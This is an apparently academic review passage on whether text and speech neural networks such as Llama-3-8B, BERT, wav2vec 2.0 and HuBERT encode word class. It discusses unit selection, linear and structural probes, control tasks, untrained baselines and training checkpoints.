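These figures are hard to interpret. The classifier received a list of the units that had contributed most to the model's prediction, not their activations, and that list depends on the word the model was about to choose. Some of the accuracy may also come from the preceding word, because *the* usually comes before a noun and *to* often comes before a verb, and the beginnings had been chosen to be predictable. Saki Norouzi and colleagues do not report how well a classifier would do with random units or with the preceding word alone.

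The published table shows no loss of accuracy after the chi-squared test removed units, but it is weak evidence that those units were unnecessary. In 31 of the 32 layers, all the scores before and after the removal are identical to two decimal places, for both types of classifier and for both training and test data. In the last layer, the test had removed more than half of the 202 units. Classifiers with such different inputs would rarely agree so exactly, so the table may contain the same results twice.

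### Ranking units and reading from them

A classifier that reads word class from selected units may score well because the selection was good or because the classifier is good at making use of poor units. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They ranked the 768 units in each of three layers of a multilingual version of BERT by how relevant they were to properties such as word class, tense and number. Two of their rankings came from probes: a linear one, and one that assumes that each unit's activations follow a bell curve. Their third used no probe. It scored each unit by

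r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the unit's average activation for words with the value z, such as past tense, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. They then gave each ranking to both probes, and added reversed and random rankings for comparison.

In about half of the 156 cases, the units at the top of any ranking gave better accuracy than random units, which did better than those at the bottom. In many others, including most of the tests of word class, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of units. In these cases, the bell-curve probe did better with random units, or even with those at the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe did with the units at the top of its own ranking. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation. Pronouns, articles and other function words are few and frequent, so a probe can learn the class of each one separately. The high accuracy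 for Llama-3-8B would need a similar comparison before it could count as evidence for the particular units selected.

Antverg and Belinkov also tested which ranking best found the units that the model uses. They shifted the activity of the top units from the average for one value towards the average for another, then checked whether the model's predicted word changed accordingly, for instance from *makes* to *made*. The ranking without a probe did best in most of these tests, although it usually came last when they read properties from the units. For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 of its units changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of cases, compared with 25% for 80 units from the bell-curve ranking. Units A and B illustrate a possible reason. The ranking without a probe uses the difference between averages, which favours units with large swings in activity. These swings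 have more effect on later layers, even if a quieter unit is more reliable for a probe.

Still, the three rankings agreed on more units than expected by chance, and for most properties the top units contained more information than random ones, so the rankings were not arbitrary. But successfully reading a property from units does not prove that the ranking found the right ones, or that the model uses them.

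Saki Norouzi and colleagues did test whether Llama-3-8B uses its units. They switched off all 5,228 and counted how often the next predicted word changed to another class. As a control, they switched off the same number of random units in each layer:

| Class of the original prediction | Changed without random units | Changed without the selected units |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 4.1% | 59.2% |
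| Verb | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverb | 0.85% | 37% |
| Noun | 4.9% | 22.3% |

The average is 3.6% when random units are removed and 41.2% when the selected ones are, so the selected units clearly matter to the model's predictions. It is less clear that they matter because of word class, since the first step of the search chose units that contribute a great deal to predictions of any kind, and most random units contribute little. A fairer control would remove units that are equally influential but unrelated to word class, such as the roughly 1,400 candidates that failed the chi-squared test. The units for all four classes were also removed together, so the experiment does not show whether removing the noun units would harm the prediction of nouns in particular.

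The model could also have broken down. When Antverg and Belinkov set most of the units in a BERT layer to zero, the model mainly predicted meaningless punctuation. A change from a noun to a comma is a change of word class, but it doesn't show that the removed units represented nouns. Only 1.1% of units were removed in Llama-3-8B, but they were among the most influential.

### A unit for verbs of saying

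Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe a unit in a text model that comes closer to tracking a grammatical category. This unit, which they call a speech-verb unit, responds to written verbs of saying. The model learned from simple stories under a rule that forced about 98% of its weights to zero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which a researcher can examine one at a time.

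Judged by its activity, the unit detects verbs such as *said*, *whispered* and *announced*. Its activity is lowest at *is* and *are*. To see why, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim looked at its incoming weights. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote short computer functions, each a guess at where the weight matters, for instance at any of a list of words. They scored a guess by removing the weight everywhere except where the function applied:

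recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E_w − E₀)

E₀ is the complete model's prediction error, E_w is its error without the weight, and E_f is its error when the weight is present only where the function applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.0004, but keeping it only at verbs of saying reduces this rise to 0.00004. The recovery is then 0.9. The researchers also ran the opposite test, keeping the weight everywhere except at verbs of saying, which should recover almost nothing. A good guess must pass both tests, and its function must apply to at most half of the text.

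The unit has 86 incoming weights that are not zero. The 20 strongest fell into five groups:

| Number of weights | Where they matter | Role given to them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | *said*, *roared*, *whispered* and similar verbs | raise the unit's activity |
| 3 | *thought*, *believed*, *understood* | lower it |
| 1 | *would*, *could* | lowers it |
| 7 | commas and full stops | lower it at the boundaries of clauses |
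| 3 | particular words or phrases, such as *as* | narrower roles |

The weights showed two things that the activity did not. First, some weights push the unit down for verbs of thinking, so it separates them from verbs of saying and is a poor candidate for a general verb unit. Second, the low activity at *is* and *are* depends largely on punctuation. In these stories, the two words often come shortly after a comma or full stop, and the punctuation lowers the activity. Someone who saw only the activity might have concluded that the unit recognises *is* and *are*.

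Some weights support this account less well than others. The weight for *would* and *could* had a recovery of only 0.27, well below the required 0.75. The weight for *as* had a recovery of 1.22, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat values above 1 as numerically unreliable. Because the functions mostly list words, it is also unknown whether the unit would respond to a verb of saying that was rare in the stories. The incoming weights show only what activates the unit, not what the rest of the model does with it.

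To test the method more widely, they wrote functions for a sample of weights and scored the functions again on ten new samples of text. In the story model, 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed reliably. In a model of the same design without the rule about zeros, only 1.5% did, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary text model, 0.4%. Reading a unit weight by weight is therefore not yet an option for a model like Llama-3-8B or for a standard speech recogniser. The new samples also came from the same collections as the old ones, so the method has not yet been tested on text from other collections, as unit 221 in BERT was when it failed.

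### Selective units without training

A unit can be selective even in an untrained network. Researchers have found units that respond selectively to faces, and others that respond to a particular number of objects, in image networks whose weights were still random. A unit with random weights computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs, so if two categories of input already differ, some units' sums will differ between them too.

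If the inputs are lists of 100 numbers and the averages of two categories lie three standard deviations apart, a typical random unit separates the categories by only about 0.2 standard deviations. But the best of 4,096 such units will separate them by about 1.1. A researcher who picks that unit and publishes its responses would seem to have found a detector, even though training did not produce the separation.

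Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that these autoencoders find features that look interpretable even in transformers with random weights. They can do this because a random network still preserves much of the information in its input. If the word *river* produces a distinctive pattern of activity, an autoencoder can assign a feature to that pattern, and a reader will label it "river". The label is correct, but the feature isn't evidence of anything the transformer learned.

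Untrained units should distinguish nouns from verbs in text less easily than faces from other objects in images. Faces already look alike as inputs, while *dog* and *table* have nothing in common if each word starts with its own random pattern. With 1,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, the random differences between words would largely cancel out, so even the best of 4,096 untrained units would separate the averages of the two classes by less than 0.2 standard deviations. The separation could be larger if a few very common words dominate the text, or if the network mixes in earlier words and so carries over traces of *the* before nouns. In speech, the sound of shared endings such as *-ing* would also increase it.

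Researchers can check for these effects by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Neither Saki Norouzi and colleagues nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report such a comparison, but both studies also have evidence beyond selectivity. Removing the units from Llama-3-8B changed its predictions far more than removing random units, and the weights of the speech-verb unit were scored by how much they reduced the story model's errors. A random weight in an untrained network might well respond to *said*, but would help predict the next word only by accident.

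## Reading word class from speech models with probes

Nobody appears to have found a single unit in a speech recogniser that responds to nouns or verbs as a whole. Word class could be spread across the units of a layer, so researchers look for it with probes. A probe's score is easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because the probe, unlike the network, learns from examples labelled with word class.

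### How a linear probe works

Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues (2024), in *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?*, probed LeBenchmark, a model of the wav2vec 2.0 type that had trained on 7,000 hours of French speech without transcripts. It has 24 transformer layers, each of which puts out 1,024 numbers per time step. Their procedure is typical:

1. They froze the model's weights, played it recordings of mostly spontaneous French speech and saved the activations of every layer.
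2. An alignment program estimated when each word began and ended. They averaged the activations over the time steps in between, so that each word had one list of 1,024 numbers per layer.
3. They took the class of each word from a treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical labels. This one distinguishes 20 classes.
4. For each layer, they trained a classifier on 80% of the data, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and measured its accuracy on the remaining 10%.

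The classifier is linear. For every class c it multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds a constant b, and it then turns these scores into probabilities:

s_c = w_c · h + b_c

P(c) = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(s_k)

In the two-unit code from the first section, two nouns had activations of (0.9, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.1), and two verbs had (0.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.3). With only two classes, the probabilities depend only on the noun score minus the verb score. Suppose training gives this difference a weight of 10 on the first unit and −10 on the second. The difference is then 2 for both nouns, which gives a probability of 0.88 for "noun", and −2 for both verbs, which gives a probability of 0.12.

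Probes read word class most accurately from the middle layers of LeBenchmark. Accuracy was 36.8% in the first layer, rose to 65.5% in layer 15 and fell steeply in the last three layers. For a baseline network with the same design but random weights, accuracy stayed at about 24% in every layer.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks, since guessing works better with few classes than with many. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, used the relative error reduction instead:

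RER = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. Their baseline always guessed the most common label. If the baseline is the untrained network instead, the French result is (0.655 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 55%.

### Phonemes in DeepSpeech2

Seven years earlier, Belinkov and Glass had used a similar method to look for phonemes in DeepSpeech2. They trained their classifier on single time steps instead of averages, using English sentences with a time stamp for every speech sound. Accuracy was higher with the network's first layer, which applies small filters across the spectrogram, than with the spectrogram itself, but it dropped sharply at the second such layer. It then rose through the recurrent layers until the fifth of seven, where it reached the 33.7% reported earlier, and fell in later layers. At the fifth layer, the classifier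 made 28% fewer errors than it would have by always guessing the most common sound.

Broader categories, such as vowels and nasals, were easiest to read from the spectrogram and the first layer, so the network seems mostly to have preserved this information rather than created it. Affricates, such as the *ch* in *church*, were an exception. The fifth recurrent layer separated them from other sounds better than the spectrogram did, perhaps because an affricate combines two sounds and takes more context to recognise.

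A layer with a low score may still carry the information, because some of it can lie in neighbouring time steps. When Belinkov and Glass gave the classifier those steps as well, accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points.

### Sentence trees

A word's class is closely related to its role in the sentence. Linguists often draw these roles as a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In *the dog chased cats*, *the* depends on *dog*, and *dog* and *cats* depend on *chased*.

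Dugonjić and colleagues labelled each word with the distance to its head, so that a linear probe could learn the tree. In *Alors donc c'est pour euh* ("So so it is for uh"), the head of *Alors* is *est*, three words later, so its label is +3. Using layer 14, the probe found the right head for 52% of words, compared with 35% in the untrained network. That is 26% fewer errors, about half the reduction they achieved for word class. The probe did best when the head was the next or the previous word, or when the word had no head.

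The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced for text models in 2019, reads the whole tree from distances. It learns a matrix B that transforms the activations of every word, and measures the distance between words i and j by

d²(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B until this squared distance is as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree. For *the dog chased cats*, a perfect result would be:

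| Word | Position after B | Squared distance to *the* | Links to *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| chased | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| cats | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Ordinary distances could not represent every tree this way. If three words all depend on one verb, each is one link from the verb and two links from each of the other words. With ordinary distances, every pair would have to lie on directly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three words.

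To recover a tree from the distances, the researchers choose the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) reports that this method found 82.5% of the links in English sentences using layer 15 of the large version of BERT, and 77.0% using ELMo, an older text model with recurrent layers. Distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so a related probe estimates how deep each word lies in the tree. It identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences.

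Shen and colleagues looked for sentence structure in speech models in two other ways. First, they averaged a layer's activations over a whole sentence and used a probe to predict how many levels deep the sentence's phrases were nested. Long sentences tend to have more levels, so they compared this probe with one given only the number of words. They also made a comparison using a bag of words, which lists the words in a sentence without their order. Second, they tested whether the similarity between two sentences' activations could predict how many pieces their syntax trees had in common, once the words had been removed from the trees.

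In both tests, the middle layers of the speech models did best. For sentence depth, the activations beat the bag of words only when the probe also received the word count. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the grammatical information in these models is tied to particular words. They also found that performance dropped in the last layers, as Dugonjić and colleagues saw in French. The drop was smaller after fine-tuning on transcripts, and absent in a model further trained only to match speech to images. This is probably because the last layers of a self-supervised model prepare its predictions about sound, and grammar is less useful for predicting sound than for producing a transcript.

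### Comparing with an untrained network

A probe can succeed on an untrained network, as can a search for selective units. Some speech recognition systems pass the sound through a random recurrent network and train only the part that interprets the network's output.

Chrupała and colleagues tested how much this matters for phonemes. They probed trained and untrained versions of two speech recognisers and a network that matched spoken captions to images. Probes that used activations pooled over a whole utterance to predict which phonemes occurred in it did clearly better on the trained versions. But for one of the three networks, a probe that read single time steps did only slightly better on the trained version. They noted that earlier probing studies of phonemes, including Belinkov and Glass's, had no untrained network for comparison. It is therefore unknown how much of the 33.7% came from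 DeepSpeech2's training.

LeBenchmark easily passes this test, scoring 65.5% against the untrained network's 24%. But Dugonjić and colleagues don't report how common the most frequent word class was, so the untrained network may have done no better than always guessing that class. If its random layers scrambled the sound too thoroughly for a linear probe to read, LeBenchmark's higher score may only mean that the trained model presents the sound in a more readable form.

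Comparison with a baseline network can also understate what a model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) read word class from the second layer of ELMo with 96.6% accuracy. They got 96.3% after passing ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context, through a recurrent network with random weights. Judging by these figures alone, ELMo's second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about word class, but the two probes may have reached similar scores in different ways.

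### Control tasks

To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task that has nothing to do with grammar. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 word-class labels at random and kept that label for every occurrence. *Cat* might always count as an adverb and *ran* as a plural noun. The only way to get these labels right is to recognise the word and remember its label. The accuracy on real word classes minus the accuracy on random labels shows how far the probe does better than memorising. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, but it is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit, so the table calls it the gap:

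| Source of the activations | Probe | Word class | Random labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained recurrent layer | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on word class is weak evidence that ELMo encodes it. A probe with 10 hidden units scored only 0.1 points lower on word class but 12.2 points lower on the random labels. Dropout, which restrains a classifier by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help.

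The last two rows suggest why the untrained network came so close to ELMo's second layer. Random labels were easier to learn from the untrained network, so it must have preserved word identity more clearly, and knowing a word is usually enough to know its class. ELMo's second layer made individual words harder to recognise but gave slightly better accuracy on word class. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied on something other than word identity in that layer.

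Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess for unknown words, which makes the task a poor imitation of real grammar. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on the random labels of a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on word class. This would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite.

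The contradiction comes from assuming that success with random labels is due to the probe alone. With random labels, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the first layer of ELMo and 65.2% on the second, so the score also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from that layer. A control task is most useful for comparing several probes on one layer.

Some measures avoid the problem because they require no training. Chrupała and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether utterances with similar phonemes have similar activations. To calculate the similarity of two strings of phonemes, they divided the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracted the result from 1. *Cat* and *bat* differ in one phoneme of three, so their similarity is 0.67. This method clearly separated trained from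 untrained networks when applied to whole utterances, but found little in either when applied to single time steps. A classifier could read phonemes from some of those same activations, so the method can miss information that is present.

### Words the probe already knows

The French probe may have learned which words are verbs without using their role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates this risk with the word *walk*. Dugonjić and colleagues split their data at random and do not mention keeping each word to one part of the split, so common words such as *est* probably occurred in both. They used a linear probe, which limits memorisation, but ran no control task.

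Testing the probe on words absent from its training prevents it from succeeding by memorizing each word's class. De Heer Kloots and colleagues did this in their study of Dutch, using 50 nouns, 50 verbs, 50 adjectives and 50 adverbs, with no word in both the training and test sets. A probe that succeeds on new words must have found something that many words of a class share, though this could still be a typical ending or length.

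Ambiguous words provide a stricter test. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of recordings of *run* as a noun and as a verb, and trains the probe only on other words. Knowing the word then gives only 50% accuracy, and any higher score must come from context or pronunciation. A model that uses context should also do better on these words than one with a fixed vector per word. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared published results for text and found that word class was easier to read from recurrent networks than from fixed word vectors, as they expected for words whose class varies. None of the speech studies in this section reports a separate score for ambiguous words.

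Even this test needs to be compared with a probe that receives only the preceding word, a baseline missing from the search for units in Llama-3-8B. In *the run*, the activations for *run* contain some information about *the*, so a probe might learn only that a word after *the* is a noun.

### Predicting activations from features

*Beyond Decodability*, a study from May 2026, deals with word identity by reversing the direction of the probe. Its encoding probe takes linguistic features as input and predicts the network's activations from them. The researchers then leave out one group of features, fit the probe again and see how much worse it does. They measure this by the unexplained variance

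UV = Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is an actual activation, x̂ is the prediction and x̄ is the average. Suppose all the features together leave 60% of the variance unexplained. If this rises to 62% without the grammatical features and to 66% without the features that describe the words, then grammar accounts for two points that the word features cannot supply.

In the experiment, the word features were fastText vectors, which represent a word with the same 100 numbers in every sentence. The grammatical features included word class, the type of link to the head and the depth of the tree. In both BERT and wav2vec 2.0, leaving out either group made the predictions worse, and leaving out the word vectors had the larger effect. Both effects were smaller in wav2vec 2.0, but the effect of leaving out the grammatical features is still evidence against the view that grammar is readable from speech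 models only because they identify words.

The effect of the grammatical features is not yet evidence for word class in particular, because they also included the word's position in the sentence and the number of words, either of which could have produced it. The word vectors also don't fully identify the word. A linear classifier predicted the correct word class from them only 62.8% of the time, while guessing each word's most frequent class is right about 92% of the time. Some of what the grammatical features added could therefore have been information about the word itself.

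A group's measured contribution also depends on how many features it has. When the researchers compressed the word vectors to 25 numbers, the vectors kept on average about 57% of their contribution. Words may therefore seem to matter more than grammar partly because there are more word features. It is safer to compare one group of features across several networks, as the researchers advise.

### Duration, stress, frequency and suffixes

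Word classes also differ in sound. Articles and prepositions are very common words that are mostly short and unstressed, while nouns are longer and usually have a stressed syllable. A probe choosing among 20 classes could beat guessing by using word length alone. Such cues are easy to find in speech models. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) could read pitch, stress and phoneme boundaries even from the earliest checkpoints of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

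The most direct check is to train the same probe on the word's duration, pitch and average spectrogram, but Dugonjić and colleagues do not report such an acoustic baseline. The closest substitute is LeBenchmark's first layer, where the transformer has processed the sound least. Measured against that layer's 36.8%, the best layer reduces error by 45%, compared with 55% when measured against the untrained network. Most of the improvement over the untrained network therefore arises between the first layer and layer 15, which is hard to explain by duration or loudness alone.

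Keshishian, Mischler and colleagues used another control in *Parallel hierarchical encoding of linguistic representations in the human auditory cortex* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). To test whether a unit's activity reflected how common a word is, they grouped words by number of phonemes and shuffled the frequencies within each group, so *cat* might receive the frequency of *dog* but not that of *elephant*. If the true frequencies predict the activity better than 100 shuffled versions do, word length cannot be the reason. The same procedure would work for word class if labels were exchanged only between words of equal length.

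Suffixes require a different check, because plural nouns share their final sound with verbs such as *runs*. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* describes a test with 753 nouns and 52 verbs whose forms belong clearly to one class. For example, the researchers took the difference between the activations for *daughter* and *daughters*, added it to those for *own*, and ranked all 334,008 recorded words by their distance from the result to see where *owns* came. A random difference would put the right word at about 94,000th place. In wav2vec 2.0, the right word ranked an average of only 34.7 places lower when the difference came from the other word class than when it came from the same one. The gap was 7.1 places in a projection of the activations that was trained to tell words apart. The activations therefore distinguish the two endings slightly, but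 a probe that had learned to recognize plural nouns by their sound would probably accept many verbs.

More complicated probes seem more likely to misclassify a word because of its ending. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments with text, the probe with a hidden layer often classified names such as *Dataproducts* as plural because they end in *s*. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Researchers can also remove information about sounds from a model's activations before they probe them. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* estimates the average activation for each phoneme and subtracts it from every time step in which that phoneme occurs. In the ninth layer of HuBERT, this cut the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%, while words remained easy to identify. Subtracting the average for each sequence of three phonemes reduced word identification more, especially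 for words of three to six phonemes. In the best layers, however, the probe still identified words far better than a guess based on their length, so these layers must contain information from beyond the nearest sounds. But a probe that can identify words can also memorise the class of each one, so the method rules out explanations based on local sounds but not memorisation.

### A recogniser compared with the brain

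Keshishian and colleagues applied their controls to a recurrent speech recogniser that had learned to transcribe speech letter by letter from about 2,000 hours of English telephone conversations. Six layers of 640 units each process the sound, and a seventh layer processes the letters already written. The researchers played the same 30 minutes of stories to the recogniser and to fifteen epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

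For each of 291 recording sites that responded to speech, the team found the layer of the recogniser whose activity best predicted the site's activity. Sites best predicted by deeper layers tended to be further from the primary auditory cortex, where the cortex first processes sound (a correlation of 0.613). Linear probes read pitch most easily from early layers, and properties of words, such as how many words have related meanings, from later ones. The team did not test for word class.

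They then compared three versions of the recogniser: one trained on English, one trained on French, and one with random weights. All three could use later as well as earlier sound. The untrained network showed no strong sign of any of the properties, so depth alone had not produced them. The French version represented the pitch of the English stories as well as the English version did, and phonemes fairly well, but it represented word meanings poorly. Surprisingly, it also held a fair amount of information about how common the English words were. It had never learned those words, so their sounds must partly reveal their frequency. A word-class probe could use this information, because articles and prepositions are far more common than most nouns.

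Fadelli (2026), in *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages*, quotes the study's senior author, Nima Mesgarani, who suspects that this order of processing is a "robust, efficient computational solution" that both evolution and training produced. The untrained network supports the claim that the recogniser's order depends on learning. But the team did not use that network to predict brain activity. Some of the match with the brain could arise simply because later stages in both systems combine sound over longer periods.

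### From a readable class to units and use

If a linear probe predicts word class from a layer's activations better than all these baselines, on new and ambiguous words, some direction in those activations separates the classes. None of these speech studies combines all the controls. The French and Dutch results make such a direction likely, but they don't show how much it reflects grammar rather than the sound and identity of words.

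The probe's accuracy does not show how many units are involved. Like Elman's clustering tree, it would stay the same if someone rotated the activations, since the probe's weights could rotate with them. The weights do not reliably show the number of units either, because if two units always have the same activation, the probe can put all its weight on one or divide it between them and make the same predictions.

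A property that a probe can identify accurately may also explain little of a layer's activity. In *Beyond Decodability*, an ordinary probe applied to wav2vec 2.0 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy (averaged over speakers) and the phoneme with 70.3% (averaged over phonemes). Yet phonetic features contributed more than speaker identity to predicting the activations.

A probe can also read a property more accurately from a network that performs worse at its own task. Belinkov and Glass could identify phonemes with 37.8% accuracy from a smaller version of DeepSpeech2, compared with 33.7% from the full version, but the smaller version had a higher word error rate, 15% against 12%. After wav2vec 2.0 was fine-tuned to transcribe speech, a probe could still identify the speaker better than by guessing, although the correct transcript is the same whoever speaks. Word class could likewise remain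 readable in a recogniser that does not need it to choose words.

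## When the categories appear during training

Researchers can partly reconstruct how a network came to separate nouns from verbs by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They run the same test on every copy and plot the scores as a learning curve. If a property is readable at the first checkpoint, it comes from the sound or the network's design, with little contribution from training. If it appears later, the curves show what the network had already learned by then.

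### Six models trained on Dutch

De Heer Kloots and colleagues followed their six Dutch models through the first 100,000 training steps and tested every thousandth one. Two of the models were of the wav2vec 2.0 type. Two were first-round HuBERT models, and two were second-round ones, which predict clusters of a first-round model's activity. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. All the test recordings came from audiobooks read by one man, so differences between voices could not affect the scores. The team tested nine kinds of structure:

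| Structure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | recordings that sound alike have similar activity |
| Speech sounds | recordings of the same sound group together |
| Syllables | recordings of the same syllable group together |
| Syllable types | different syllables of one pattern, such as consonant–vowel, group together |
| Words | recordings of the same word group together |
| Word meaning | words with similar meanings have similar activity |
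| Homophones | activity differs between words that sound the same |
| Word class | different words of the same class group together |
| Sentence structure | distances between words match the dependency tree |

Many of the Dutch homophones are forms of a single word, such as the singular *brigade* and the plural *brigaden*.

The word-class test used three recordings of each of 200 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A method called linear discriminant analysis looked for the three directions in a layer's 768 activations that best separate the four classes. The silhouette score then measured the separation along these directions. For each recording it is

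s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other recordings of the same class, and b is the average distance to the recordings of the nearest other class. Suppose a noun lies 2 units from the other nouns on average and 4 from the verbs, its nearest other class. Its score is then 0.5. If the verbs were also 2 units away, it would be 0, and if they were only 1 unit away, −0.5. The layer's score is the average over all test recordings.

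The team used 480 of the recordings to find the directions. That is fewer than the number of activations, so some direction would separate those recordings perfectly even if the activations were random numbers. The team therefore calculated the score only from the other recordings, which were all of words that did not appear in the first 480.

In the wav2vec 2.0 models, the acoustic score rose steeply in the first 10,000 steps and then hardly changed. At around 10,000 steps, most of the other scores passed those of a baseline network trained on non-speech sounds. The word class score did so at around 25,000 steps and the sentence structure score at around 50,000. Before about 25,000 steps, the speech model separated word classes no better than the baseline did, so general features of sound, such as a word's length, could explain any separation it showed.

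The step at which a score overtakes the baseline also depends on how high the baseline is. If two scores both rise from zero by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, the one with a baseline of 0.10 will overtake it at 10,000 steps and the one with a baseline of 0.25 at 25,000, although the model learns both properties at the same speed. The team therefore also fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of scores and noted when the model reached 95% of its best score. Word class and sentence structure again came last in the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models, whatever their starting weights.

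After fine-tuning to transcribe speech, wav2vec 2.0 checkpoints from step 10,000 had a word error rate of 48% on audiobooks, and those from step 100,000 had a rate of about 20%. Word class became readable between these steps, but so did sentence structure, and other scores were still rising, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

### HuBERT's second round

The second-round HuBERT models learned the different structures more nearly in parallel and stored them differently across layers. In the wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models, sounds and syllables were clearest in earlier layers, while words, word class and sentence structure were mostly clearest in the seventh of the 12 layers. In second-round HuBERT, word class and sentence structure were clearest in earlier layers than sounds, syllables and words, which remained easy to read in the last layers.

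The second-round model is very unlikely to have copied word class from its training targets, which came from the sixth layer of a first-round model. That layer separated word classes no better than the baseline, yet the second-round model's best word-class score was higher than the first-round model's. The second-round targets contained less acoustic detail and more information about speech sounds than the first-round targets, and predicting them evidently led the model to learn grammatical structure that they barely contained.

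Longer training does not explain the difference between HuBERT's first and second rounds. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 steps, as many as their two HuBERT rounds combined, and it still resembled the first-round HuBERT models. Tanibata and colleagues compared HuBERT's two rounds after 250,000 steps each and found that phonemes were easiest to read from layer 5 in the first round and layer 9 in the second.

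### Pitch, stress and phonemes

Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English and began testing after only 100 steps, when the networks had learned almost nothing. Their scores combine misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

| Property | After 100 steps | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76–0.79 |
| High or low pitch for the speaker | about 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 |
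| Position of stress in a word | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Which of 38 phonemes | about 0.18 | 0.76–0.83 |

Most of the information about boundaries and pitch was present almost from the start of training, but information about phoneme identity was not, so training must have produced most of it.

The team tested a prediction based on research with infants, who perceive pitch in their first months but take most of a year to adapt to the phonemes of their language. If the models developed in the same order, they should have picked up pitch and stress before anything to do with phonemes. But phoneme boundaries, which often coincide with an abrupt change in the sound, could be read from the models as early as pitch. The team concluded that the order in which properties appear depends on how far they are from the raw sound, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues had suggested. The team trained each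 model only once and had no baseline trained on other sounds.

Word class fits this account, since no particular sound marks a noun. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also raise another explanation that fits. Recognising a word's class often requires the words around it, and the models may only start combining information across words late in training. Word class would then appear late because it depends on a longer stretch of speech, regardless of how abstract it is.

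### Speech models compared with text models

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, used the structural probe for phonemes and word meanings as well as sentence trees. In each case, linguists supply a distance. For two vowels it is the number of articulatory features they do not share, such as the height of the tongue. For two nouns it is the number of links between them in WordNet, a database that places *dog* under *carnivore* and *carnivore* under *mammal*. The team left out other word classes because a probe could otherwise score well on meaning just by telling nouns from verbs. The score is the correlation between the linguists' distances and those in the probe's space:

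| Structure | wav2vec 2.0 (speech) | Pythia, 1.4 billion weights (text) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 0.75 | not tested | not tested |
| Noun meanings | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Sentence structure | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

An untrained speech model scored 0.2 on vowels. Models trained on French, music or everyday sounds mostly did much worse than those trained on English, so exposure to English matters.

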